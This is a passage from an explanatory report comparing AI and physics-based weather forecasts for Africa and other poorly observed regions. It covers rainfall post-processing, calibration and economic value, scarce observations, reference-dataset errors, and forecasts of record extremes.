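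Cooper and colleagues compared the new forecasts with a demanding version of climatology. For each date and place, they took the satellite rainfall estimates for every day within 15 days of that date in each of 21 years. These 651 estimates gave the usual chance of any amount of rain at that place and time of year.

On average across the region, the raw IFS ensemble did worse than climatology after two to three days for daily rainfall, and after less than a day for six-hour rainfall. With either the cGAN or IDR correction, its forecasts beat climatology up to seven days ahead, the longest period tested. GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese AI model, did about as well after IDR correction. Without correction, both did poorly, and GenCast was only marginally better than the IFS.

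For rainfall in this region, the correction mattered much more than the choice between an AI model and a physics-based one. An agency that can afford either a new model or a good archive for correcting its current one would probably gain more from the archive. Post-processing has also worked well elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers and found that hybrids of physics-based models and machine learning gave some of the largest and most consistent gains.

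GraphCast with IDR had the best regional average by a small margin, largely because of its results in the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. The IFS with cGAN did better in the populous parts of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda, so an agency that picked its model by the regional average would have chosen the worse one for most of its public. The regional average gives a square of forest or ocean as much weight as Nairobi, and because the CRPS is in millimetres, wet places affect the average more than dry ones.

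In some places, no correction helped much. The cGAN forecasts did not reliably beat climatology over the Congo rainforest, and improved little or not at all in northern Somalia and the deserts further north. A gain in western Ethiopia in the first test year did not recur in the second.

The team was testing its own system and trained some versions after seeing results for the first test year. The second year is a fairer test because all the models were finished before its data existed, and the ranking stayed much the same. Both years share another weakness, which is that the team judged the correction against IMERG, the same satellite product used to train it. A forecast can therefore score well by repeating IMERG's errors.

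Cooper and colleagues could not yet include the AIFS, because no full year of its forecasts fell outside the training data. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's AI ensemble with the IFS ensemble for wind near the ground. The raw IFS forecasts had substantially lower CRPS at every lead time, and their stated ranges contained the observed wind more reliably. The IFS remained ahead after post-processing. The parity found for East African rain therefore does not extend to wind, and an agency that forecasts gales needs a separate check for it.

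### Heavy rain

The cGAN underestimates how often very heavy rain occurs, and above about 80 mm a day it does so more than the raw IFS. Such days barely affect the average CRPS and get little emphasis in the cGAN's training. Applying quantile mapping to the cGAN's output corrected the frequency of heavy rain but worsened the average CRPS. A provider could therefore truthfully report a better average score for a system that is less useful for flood warnings.

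Scoring forecasts only on days when floods occurred would give a very high score to a system that forecast a flood every day. Messori and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the *forecaster's dilemma*. It also limits the Malawi team's studies of Cyclone Jude and the December rain, which could not show how often the model forecasts such rain on days when none falls. A better approach is to keep every day in the test and give more weight to large amounts of rain. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* does this by multiplying the squared gap inside the integral by a weight, for example 0 below 50 mm and 1 above it.

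Another approach is to calibrate the forecast for the rainfall amounts that cause trouble. Nath, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based rainfall forecasts for Early Warnings over the Greater Horn of Africa*, describe the cGAN as a "jack of all thresholds" and add a logistic regression for a few chosen amounts. The regression fits a curve that relates the ensemble's output to how often rain exceeded an amount such as 40 mm in a day.

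Nath, Koros and colleagues report on this work in a paper that *npj Natural Hazards* accepted in 2026. *Predicting East Africa's rainfall extremes with calibrated, hybrid physical and AI systems*, which appears to be an earlier version, reports "encouraging" improvements at higher rainfall amounts in case studies. In some sub-regions, the AI-corrected forecasts also matched the observed frequency of extremes better at longer lead times. The analysis used rain gauges as well as satellite data, which partly addresses the worry about IMERG. However, it still covers rainfall amounts that occur often enough for their frequency to be measured, and good calibration for a 40 mm day does not guarantee good calibration for unprecedented rain or record heat.

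Forecasters can use this second step through a web tool, SEWAA's *Ensemble Logistic Regression*. They choose a district, such as Nairobi or Kiambu, and a rainfall amount between 40 and 60 mm a day. The project also publishes reliability ratings for three test years, by rainfall amount and lead time, which forecasters can look up before relying on the probabilities.

The system still depends on its provider because each run needs ECMWF data that requires special credentials. According to SEWAA's *Project Documentation*, the automatic version deletes the raw forecasts to save disk space and keeps only processed histograms. An agency could later use the histograms to check the stated chance of 50 mm of rain at one place, but not whether the maps showed a realistic rain pattern. It would be worth keeping the full maps, at least for days with severe forecasts.

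### What a wrong probability costs

A trader in a flood-prone market can move the stock at a cost C or leave it and lose L if there is a flood. If the chance of a flood is p, leaving it costs p × L on average. Moving it is cheaper whenever p × L is more than C, so the rule is:

act if p > C/L

If moving stock costs a trader 10 and a flood would cost 100, the trader should move it whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google's ensemble model, credits this rule to Thompson (1952). The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which is rarely quite true.

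Suppose the forecast gives a 5% chance when the true chance is 15%. The trader leaves the stock and loses 15 on average, which is 5 more than moving it would have cost. A forecast of 40% would have been further from the truth but cost nothing, because the trader should move the stock at either 15% or 40%. An error in the probability costs money only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of someone's threshold for acting. An agency with little data should therefore first check calibration near the probabilities at which its public has to act.

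The standard way to express the benefit of a forecast is *relative economic value*. It compares the average expense of someone who follows the forecast with the expense under climatology and under a perfect forecast:

value = (E_climatology − E_forecast) / (E_climatology − E_perfect)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast no better than climatology has a value of 0. In the form given in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour rainfall forecasts, the average expense is

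E_forecast = [ (hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L ] / number of occasions

A builder in the imaginary town pays 40 to cover fresh concrete and loses 100 if rain spoils it. Climatology always gives a 30% chance of rain, so the builder never covers the concrete and loses 30 a day on average. With the ensemble, the builder covers it on the 20 days with a 70% forecast and loses it on 16 of the other days, for an average cost of 24 a day. A perfect forecast would reduce this to 12. The ensemble's value is therefore (30 − 24)/(30 − 12), or one third. But if the danger is rain instead of flood, the ensemble has no value for the trader with the 10% threshold. Its probabilities never fall below 20%, so the trader would move the stock every day with or without it.

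Ensembles help the most people because they offer many probabilities to choose from. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.71. Many disaster precautions, such as checking on elderly neighbours in a heatwave, cost little compared with the harm they can prevent, so their ratios are low and a single forecast may be useless for them. This is a drawback of running Malawi's system with one member.

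AI and physics-based forecasts can also suit different users, depending on what protection costs them. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, compared the AIFS with ECMWF's high-resolution IFS forecast for cities exposed to natural hazards. In some Southern European cities, the IFS predicted more of the dangerous events, so it was more valuable to users whose protection was cheap. Users with expensive protection benefited more from the AIFS because it gave fewer false alarms. Moldovan and colleagues found a similar pattern for rain above 10 mm a day: the AIFS forecast it too rarely but seemed more accurate when it did.

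Olivetti and colleagues also allowed for losses that build up over repeated misses and for people who stop listening after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed which forecast was worth more, so an agency should ask what its warnings are for before comparing scores. The results cover single forecasts in particular cities and do not show which model an African or Pacific agency should use. A calibrated ensemble would make the choice easier, because a hospital and a building site could apply different thresholds to the same forecast.

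### How many forecasts a check takes

Suppose a system gives a 10% chance of a flood six times a year, and the true chance on those occasions is 5%. The agency wants to detect the error with the usual standards: at most a 5% risk of rejecting a correct probability, and an 80% chance of noticing a wrong one. With p₀ for the stated probability and p₁ for the true one, the number of independent forecasts it needs is roughly

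n = [ ( 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Telling a 10% probability from a 5% one takes about 240 forecasts, or 40 years. Over that time the agency would expect about 24 floods if the true probability were 10% and about 12 if it were 5%, and chance alone could easily move the first number by nine in either direction. After five years the agency would have only 30 forecasts. Even if no flood had followed any of them, it could not reject the 10% figure, because that would happen about once in 24 times if the figure were correct.

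Larger errors show up sooner. If the true chance were 20%, the agency would need about 85 forecasts, which would take 14 years. If it were 50%, two years would usually be enough. A small agency can therefore find out fairly quickly that a system is badly wrong, but it cannot confirm from its own floods that the probabilities are accurate to within a few percentage points.

Pooling places shortens the wait. With 20 towns and six forecasts a year for each, the agency would collect 240 forecasts in two years. But the same storm often hits several towns, so their outcomes are not independent. If m towns have outcomes with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

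m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent towns. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 towns are worth fewer than two, and the check takes 21 years. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about seven, and it takes six years. Towns in different river basins or climates are therefore much more useful for this purpose than towns along one river, and a regional centre can pool data over a wider area than any of its members.

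Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. If the true chance is 15% in the highlands and 5% on the coast, a forecast of 10% for both will look perfectly calibrated in the combined record but mislead people in both places. When Cooper and colleagues fitted IDR separately at each grid point, the results were poor and required too much storage, so they grouped points mainly by elevation, assuming that places at similar heights have similar errors. This is a sensible compromise, but errors in a swamp or on an isolated mountain may differ from those in the rest of its group.

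Pooling forecasts over time is also difficult, because models change. ECMWF doubled the resolution of its ensemble 26 days into the first East African test year, and during the second it changed how the ensemble represents uncertainty. Djibouti received a new version of MAZU after seven months. Forecasts that an agency collected over 40 years would come from dozens of different systems. Hindcasts from a single model version avoid this problem, and Cooper and colleagues plan to use 20 years of them from ECMWF.

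### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Even with unlimited data, good calibration would not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) with a procedure that uses only its own past forecasts and their outcomes. Whatever the weather does, the gap between the procedure's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies becomes as small as desired in the long run.

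A simple version of the procedure forecasts only multiples of 10% and tracks how often it has rained after each. It looks for two neighbouring values, say 30% and 40%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair always exists unless some value is already exactly right, because it cannot rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. The procedure then picks one of the two values at random. Rain would improve the record at 40% and worsen it at 30%, and a dry day would do the opposite. If the odds of picking each value are set suitably, neither outcome worsens the overall record much on average.

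The procedure has to choose at random. If it were predictable, weather that turned wet after every forecast below 50% and dry after every other forecast would ruin its calibration. Real weather does not respond to forecasts, and there is no reason to think that any provider uses such a trick. But the procedure shows that a calibration chart by itself is weak evidence of skill. In the imaginary town, if rain fell independently from day to day, the procedure's forecasts would settle close to 30% and gain almost nothing on the Brier score's discrimination term.

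Economists then looked for tests that an ignorant forecaster could not pass. Alvaro Sandroni showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that making a single test stricter does not help. If a test finishes in a limited time and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can also pass it by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

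Comparing forecasters works better than testing one alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, comparing how much probability each gave to what happened can identify the informed one, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. These proofs assume that someone knows the true probabilities. No weather model provides those, but an agency can still use the idea. For example, it can count how often it rained on days when the new system gave a 60% chance of rain and the old one gave 20%. If it rained on about 60% of those days, the new system had information that the old one lacked. One or two wet seasons may provide enough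 of these days for ordinary rain, but for floods the agency would again need decades or a provider's hindcasts.

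## Missing observations and uncertain reference data

Every check described so far compares forecasts with a record of the actual weather, but much of that record is missing in the poorest countries.

### Stations, balloons and radars

WMO's Global Basic Observing Network sets a minimum number of weather stations for each country and a standard for sharing their readings. SOFF (2026), the annual report of the UN fund paying for Malawi's new stations, gives WMO's baseline for the least developed countries and small island states. Only 9% of the surface stations required there report to the standard, as do 13% of the required upper-air stations, which release balloons to measure temperature, humidity and wind high above the ground. Across 39 fragile or conflict-affected states, a total of seven surface stations report.

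Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme, received 246 of the 480 monthly reports (51%) it expected from its 40 stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories (GCOS, 2026). Web searches found no comparable WMO figure for radars, which can map the rain between stations.

WMO's *Closing the gap in observations* notes that many stations in these countries are out of order and others report irregularly, both of which lower reporting rates. The agency that owns a station can check forecasts against its readings even if they are never sent to ECMWF, as long as someone keeps them. An agency planning a local check could therefore start by finding out which of its non-reporting stations still work.

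Donors have paid for stations before, and many of the gains did not last. The number of balloon soundings that Africa supplied to global models roughly halved between 2015 and early 2020. SOFF is now funding new or upgraded networks in 26 countries, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action*. The work can be slow. In the Solomon Islands, crews have to clear unexploded Second World War bombs from some sites before construction can start.

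In February 2026, Malawi launched the $3.8 million programme described earlier. According to allAfrica's *Malawi Launches K6.6 Billion Programme to Strengthen Weather Forecasts* (2026), it covers surface stations at Kasungu, Ngabu, Mlowe and Bilira as well as the upper-air station. It also includes long-term support for operation and maintenance, which may matter more than the equipment in a country that has gone 15 years without upper-air measurements.

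ECMWF has run experiments to estimate how much extra observations in poorly covered regions would improve forecasts. According to SOFF, these observations could cut forecast errors by as much as a fifth in the Pacific islands and by over 30% in Africa. At the launch in Malawi, SOFF's director described the African figure as a reduction in forecast uncertainty, which is different from error. The forecasts in an ensemble can agree more closely with each other without getting closer to the actual weather. The figure describes improvements across a whole region, so Malawi is unlikely to gain as much from five stations.

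Ghana's weather agency would find it hard to pay for an observation network from its own budget. In 2025 it spent GH¢53.3 million on running costs and GH¢9.8 million on investment, and its operating cash flow was negative, according to The New Statesman's *Ghana must improve meteorological infrastructure to utilize AI* (2026). The agency is developing AI systems for seasonal forecasts. In November 2026 Professor Kpessa-Whyte, who heads the authority that oversees Ghana's state enterprises, warned that AI cannot supply missing observations, though it can improve forecasts. He also wanted Ghana to be able to maintain its own stations instead of relying on donors.

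AI can't replace measurements, but missing ones are easy to overlook. A reanalysis or an AI model produces a value for every place on its grid, so a map of its output doesn't show where anyone took measurements.

### How missing observations do harm twice

In a highland district with no working rain gauge, ERA5's rainfall figures are mostly a physics-based model's estimates, and an AI model trained on them learns their errors too. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "model-of-a-model". Each forecast also starts from an analysis that lacks local measurements, so its initial air over the district may be too dry. Without local readings, post-processing can do little to correct either error.

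If the forecast is wrong and a storm floods the district, the agency has no gauge reading to compare with the forecast, and ERA5's estimate for the day is a poor substitute. The missing gauge makes the forecast worse and its errors harder to detect.

Temperature is easier to measure than rain, but scarce readings can distort temperature data too. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for 2014–2016 with ERA5 to study GraphCast's mistakes, but found an error in ERA5. On about 7% of mornings, GraphCast's forecasts were up to 5°C colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km across, centred near Addis Ababa. ERA5's temperatures near the ground jumped on those mornings, while its temperatures higher up and ECMWF's own short-range forecasts did not.

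Late reports from a cluster of Ethiopian stations can make ECMWF's 9 a.m. temperature analysis too warm. These stations often miss the 9 a.m. report and send one at noon instead. When a 9 a.m. reading is missing, ECMWF's software takes one from up to three hours later and checks it against the 9 a.m. forecast. Noon is much warmer, so the difference usually exceeds the limit of 7.5°C and the software rejects the reading. On some days the difference is just under the limit, and the noon temperature goes into the 9 a.m. analysis. Where stations are plentiful, other readings would outweigh the error. This part of Ethiopia has only 20 to 30 readings for an area of about 700 by 700 km, so a few late ones can raise the analysed temperature across the whole region.

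GraphCast's training data contained these false jumps, but they had little effect on its forecasts. On normal mornings its forecasts for the region were only 0.14°C too warm. When it started from a false jump, its forecasts for 3 p.m. were on average about 0.1°C colder than usual. The jumps affected verification much more, because anyone who scored GraphCast against ERA5 would have counted errors of several degrees on mornings when the forecast was roughly right.

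ERA5's estimate of its own uncertainty was only about half the size of its errors near Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's agency and ECMWF could remedy this without new stations. The agency could make sure the 9 a.m. reports go out, and ECMWF could compare each reading with a forecast for the time it was taken, as Christensen and colleagues recommend.

### Errors that a score cannot detect

GraphCast could ignore the false jumps because they were rare. An error that is present every day looks to a model like part of the local climate, so the model learns it. Suppose a reanalysis is always 2°C too warm in one valley. An AI model trained on it is also 2°C too warm, with a random error of 1°C on top. A rival model has no constant error but a random error of 1.5°C. The typical size of each model's total error is

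error = √( constant error² + random error² )

which gives the following results.

| Model | Error against the reanalysis | Error against a thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| AI model trained on the reanalysis | 1.0°C | 2.2°C |
| Rival | 2.5°C | 1.5°C |

The AI model seems far more accurate than its rival when both are compared with the reanalysis, but its forecasts are worse for people in the valley. This may partly explain why AI models' errors in the Indian monsoon study described earlier were larger when measured against observations than against reanalysis.

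Mozaffari and colleagues point out that many public benchmarks for AI weather models also use ERA5 and therefore inherit its errors. The known problems they list include a drying trend in the southern and central Amazon that appears in reanalyses but not in observations.

They also argue that training favours rich countries, because regions with dense data dominate the error that training minimises. This is less convincing for models trained on ERA5. Its grid is as fine over Chad as over Germany, and training usually weights each grid point by its area, so a lack of stations makes the ERA5 figures for a place less reliable but doesn't reduce its weight in training. Squared error may still favour the middle latitudes, because temperature and pressure vary more there and the errors are larger.

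### Four models and three rainfall datasets

Evaluators can use rainfall datasets that combine satellite images with rain gauge measurements instead of ERA5. Several exist for Africa. Nath and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with three of Google's AI models, GraphCast, GenCast and the Functional Generative Network (FGN), a newer model that also produces ensembles. They found that the choice of rainfall dataset can change the result.

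The reference data came from three datasets. IMERG comes from the American and Japanese space agencies. RFEv2 comes from the US weather service, which developed it for famine warnings. CHIRPS, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the one most widely used to monitor drought and rainfall in Africa.

The forecasts cover 2020 to 2025, except that the IFS data omit 2023 and the FGN data start in 2022. The team applied isotonic distributional regression to every model, so that no model would score worse only because its raw output was poorly calibrated. It fitted the correction on some years and tested it on others. Because so few years were available, it fitted one correction for each climate zone instead of one for each place. It then compared each model's CRPS with climatology's for forecasts one to nine days ahead.

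In the table of results, "wet" means a grid point in a month that averages at least 1 mm of rain a day, and the differences in score are in millimetres per hour.

| Dataset | All areas | Wet areas | Dry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | AI models better than the IFS | AI models better by about 0.007 | Negligible differences |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference | AI models better by about 0.0035 | Negligible differences |
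| CHIRPS | All models except GraphCast worse than climatology | AI models better by about 0.0035 | All models worse than climatology, GraphCast by the least |

An agency that looked only at the continental average could conclude that AI models are better than the IFS, that they are no different, or that most forecasts are worse than none, depending on which dataset it used. In wet areas, the AI models were ahead on all three datasets. Their smaller lead on RFEv2 and CHIRPS doesn't necessarily mean that they help less. The IFS's lead over climatology was also about half as large on RFEv2 and CHIRPS as on IMERG, so forecasts in general may be unable to match those two datasets as closely as they match IMERG.

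Dry areas account for most of the odd result on CHIRPS. There, GraphCast's score was about 0.001 worse than climatology's, and the other models' scores were 0.015 to 0.02 worse. Nath and colleagues suspect a fault in the dataset. Because of the way CHIRPS corrects its satellite estimates, it shows zero rain wherever the usual rainfall is zero, even if some fell. A single forecast such as GraphCast's can easily be zero too, but an ensemble average is zero only if every run is dry.

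The models may also contribute, since both AI and physics-based models tend to forecast too much very light rain. The correction could be another cause, because it treats a whole climate zone alike, while climatology can capture that a particular spot is always dry in CHIRPS. Gauges in these areas, or even simple records of whether any rain fell, could help tell these explanations apart.

The team expected the IFS to do better than the AI models in mountains because its grid is finer. In wet areas above 2,000 m, the AI models' lead disappeared when measured against IMERG, and against RFEv2 the IFS was slightly ahead for most of the first week. In dry areas above 2,000 m, the IFS did better against both RFEv2 and CHIRPS. Nath and colleagues suggest that a 9 km grid can represent the sinking air that keeps some highlands dry, but not the storms that bring rain, which require a grid of about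 4 km. Few wet grid points are above 2,000 m, so the results for them are uncertain. Still, an agency in a country whose capital is in the highlands, such as Ethiopia, should not rely on a continental average.

June to September was the hardest season to forecast. It is the main rainy season in much of West Africa, where the rain comes from large clusters of thunderstorms that models represent poorly. The IFS lost its advantage over climatology after five to seven days. The AI models lost theirs at about seven days when scored against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, but kept it when scored against IMERG.

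The maps of where the AI models helped cover only 2024 and 2025, years largely outside the models' training data, and use IMERG as the reference. FGN and GraphCast scored about 3–5% better than the IFS in the Congo Basin at all lead times, and 7–10% better in eastern and southern Africa outside the June–September season. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the improvement exceeded 15% for one-day forecasts in June–September but shrank to 2–5% at longer lead times. The AI models did slightly worse than the IFS in parts of the Sahel and the Ethiopian Highlands, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

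These gains don't contradict Cooper and colleagues' finding that the IFS did better than GraphCast in populous parts of East Africa. Cooper and colleagues gave the IFS a more elaborate correction than GraphCast, while Nath and colleagues treated all the models alike.

The paper's summary figure is a median improvement of about 5% over the IFS, calculated only from grid points where the difference was statistically significant. The typical gain across all grid points is probably smaller. For FGN, more than half of the points passed the significance test on IMERG in most cases, but only about a quarter did on CHIRPS, and fewer at longer lead times. The test allows a 10% chance of a false positive, so some points would have passed even if the models were equally good.

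After correction, GraphCast scored almost as well as FGN, although FGN had significant gains over a larger area at longer lead times. An agency that can run only a single forecast may therefore lose little accuracy in its rainfall probabilities for individual places, provided it has the data to correct them.

The study did not test extreme rain separately. Its three datasets all use infrared satellite images and rain gauges, so they may share errors where gauges are scarce. A result that holds on all three is good evidence, but not as good as a comparison with local gauges. Google.org funded the work and, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

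### Do poor countries get worse forecasts?

Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, found that temperature forecasts from physics-based models are much less accurate in low-income countries, where a one-day forecast is on average worse than a seven-day forecast in a high-income country. Forecasts have improved since 1985, but the gap has persisted. Poorer countries have fewer weather stations and balloon soundings, and their stations report less often. According to Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate*, low-income countries spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather and climate information than high-income countries, although they spend more as a share of their economies.

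Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, seem to have found the opposite. They scored six AI models' forecasts for 2020 and grouped grid points by country income. At 12 hours ahead, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, apart from one near tie. By 48 hours, all six had larger errors in richer countries, and the difference kept growing with lead time.

The choice of score can explain most of this conflict. SAFE uses the root-mean-square error, which is the typical size of the error and takes no account of how much the weather varies. Most rich countries are in the middle latitudes, where the temperature changes a lot from day to day. Most poor ones are in the tropics, where it changes less. Imagine a rich country where the temperature typically differs from the seasonal average by 5°C, and a poor one where it differs by 1°C. If the typical forecast error is 2.5°C in the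 first and 0.9°C in the second, the poor country has the smaller error. But the improvement over climatology is

skill = 1 − ( forecast error / usual variation )²

which is 75% in the rich country and only 19% in the poor one. The poor country's forecast adds little to what people there already know about the season.

This also fits the change between 12 and 48 hours. At first, much of the error comes from the analysis, which is worst where observations are scarce. Later, errors grow with weather systems and can become much larger in the middle latitudes, where the weather varies more. Both findings can be true if Linsenmeier and Shrader's measure of accuracy adjusts for how much the local weather varies. The size of the gap they found suggests that it does, because a seven-day forecast for Europe would normally have a larger error in degrees than a one-day forecast for the tropics.

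The choice of variable matters less. SAFE covers temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and the height of a pressure surface at about 5.5 km. In the tropics that height hardly changes from day to day, so errors in forecasting it are bound to be small. But the pattern was the same for temperature, so the choice of variable probably affects the size of the difference more than its direction. Neither study covers rain.

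The reference data probably make forecasts for poor countries look better in SAFE than they are. All six models were trained on ERA5, and SAFE also scores them against it, so the scores don't include any errors that the models share with ERA5. This cannot explain why the pattern reversed between 12 and 48 hours, because SAFE used the same reference data for both.

Raw error is useful to someone who needs to know how many degrees a forecast may be off. For a warning service, how much a forecast improves on climatology matters more, and on that measure poor countries probably get worse forecasts. More stations would close only part of the gap. In the revised version of *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute the gap partly to weather that is inherently harder to predict in some regions.

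It is less clear whether AI widens the gap. Olivetti and Messori's *Whose weather is it?* (2025) found the AIFS better than the IFS across most regions and groups, but it worked best in rich, densely populated areas. Mozaffari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI continues the existing inequality. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti's *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (2025) later found only a weak link between wealth and how much AI improved forecasts of temperature near the ground. Terrain mattered more in the northern hemisphere, and the split between land and sea in the southern. This second study covered only the middle latitudes, which leaves out most low-income countries. Both studies used ECMWF's own data as the reference. They also measured who gained more from AI, and a country that gains less than others can still be better off than before.

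Mozaffari and colleagues propose that developers give more weight to populated and vulnerable areas when they train and score models. They also want shared public infrastructure for climate data and more investment in observations, for which they see little commercial demand. Weighting by population would stop averages from counting empty areas as much as cities. But if the reference data for a district are wrong, giving the district more weight would make the model fit the wrong figures more closely, so better observations need to come first.

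A better test of the income gap would score forecasts against stations whose readings were not used in the analysis, and measure how much the forecasts improve on local climatology. It would also compare rich and poor countries with similar climates, such as northern Australia and its tropical neighbours, to separate the effect of scarce observations from that of tropical weather. The test would be hardest to run in the countries that need it most, because the 39 fragile states have only seven reporting stations between them.

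## Rare and record-breaking weather

Most comparisons so far concern ordinary rain and temperatures. Warnings matter most for weather that a place has rarely or never had, and AI models can understate such weather for two reasons. Training on squared error makes their forecasts too moderate, and they may be unable to predict values beyond those in their training data. An ensemble can correct the first problem but not necessarily the second.

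### Why single forecasts are too moderate

Suppose tomorrow's top temperature in a coastal town depends on a sea breeze. There is a 30% chance that the breeze fails and it reaches 44°C, and a 70% chance that it arrives and the temperature stops at 38°C. The town's record is 42°C. If a model forecasts f, its expected squared error is

0.3 (44 − f)² + 0.7 (38 − f)²

The expected squared error is lowest when f is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 38 = 39.8°C. The error is then 7.6, compared with 10.8 for a forecast of 38°C and 25.2 for one of 44°C. Even a model with exactly the right chances would therefore forecast a temperature that cannot occur, and its forecast would not show the 30% chance of a new record. An ensemble would show it, because about 30 of its 100 runs would reach 44°C.

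This muting fades as the day gets closer and the outcome becomes clearer. Once the chance that the breeze fails reaches 90%, the best forecast under squared error is 43.4°C, which is above the record. However, a model that cannot extrapolate, and so never produces a value above 42°C, will miss the record even an hour ahead, and running it 100 times won't help.

### Single forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

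Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. They tested the models on every record set over land outside Antarctica in 2020. They counted a record whenever the ERA5 value at a grid point passed the 1979–2017 extreme for that point and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

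The AI models mostly had smaller errors than the IFS over the whole year, but for record-breaking weather the IFS had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time, with its largest advantage in the shortest forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. This pattern fits the early assessment in Malawi that the AI model did well in normal conditions but needed to improve on extremes.

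Muting is probably only part of the explanation, because it should matter least in short forecasts, where the AI models were furthest behind. Zhang and colleagues also shifted all the forecasts up or down by multiples of their usual variability, which should offset much of the muting. The IFS still gave fewer false alarms than the AI models when both caught the same share of records.

The choice of reference data may have made the AI models look worse. The main test scored them against ERA5 and the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis. Some ERA5 values count as records partly because ERA5 is too warm at that point, and missing that extra warmth lowered only the AI models' scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with the IFS, using the operational analysis for all of them. The IFS still did better, though that analysis comes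 from its own forecasting system.

Google had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on data from 2016 to 2021, so its training data included the records it was tested on. Its errors on those records therefore can't come only from a failure to go beyond the training data. Muting of extremes, a coarser grid than the IFS's, or the rarity of such values in training probably contributed.

The study also defines "record" broadly. An unusually warm January day counts even if July is always hotter, and one heatwave can add thousands of neighbouring grid points to the total. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because they considered ERA5's rainfall too unreliable. The study is good evidence that single AI forecasts from this generation of models understate record heat, cold and wind. The AI models also tended to fail on the same records, so consulting a second one gives an agency less of an independent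 check than it might expect.

### AI ensembles on record heat

AI ensembles did much better in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers compared the operational versions of GenCast and FGN with the IFS ensemble and a post-processed version of it, for temperatures over land in 2022. They scored forecasts for all days, and again counted a record when the temperature passed the 1979–2017 maximum for the place and month, but this time they also matched the hour.

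| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Improvement in Brier score for records over the raw IFS, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Post-processed IFS | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

The last column compares the number of records that occurred with the number implied by the forecast probabilities, so the ideal value is 1. The raw IFS ensemble underestimated the probability of records. Post-processing greatly reduced the number of records it missed entirely, but made it predict too many. The AI ensembles missed few records and were also close to calibrated.

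FGN and GenCast also beat the IFS at 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every AI run, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. Some misses are unavoidable because the forecasts are averages over a grid box, while each station measures a single point. Even so, a forecaster relying on the AI runs without local correction would have been unprepared for those records.

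The study covers one year and only temperature, which is smoother and easier to predict than rain or cyclone winds. The gains were smallest over Africa and the southern extratropics. For records in the southern extratropics, GenCast was only 1–2% better than the IFS, while FGN was 9–12% better. Post-processing the IFS, which helped a lot elsewhere, improved it by only 2–3% over Africa. The station test required data from at least 20 different years and a land grid point within 30 km, so it is probably least informative about small islands and countries with short records. ECMWF has also moved its ensemble to a finer grid since 2022.

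Reference datasets also disagree about when records happened. For 2022, ERA5 has 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both, or 51% of ERA5's records and 40% of the analysis's. The results in the table use the operational analysis, on which GenCast and FGN had been fine-tuned. Against ERA5, the ranking was mixed, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. The pattern reversed for 2020 with an older GenCast trained only on ERA5, which beat the IFS when scored against ERA5 and came last against the operational analysis. In this study, station data could resolve the disagreement, and they favoured the AI ensembles, but a country with few stations cannot check which dataset is right in this way.

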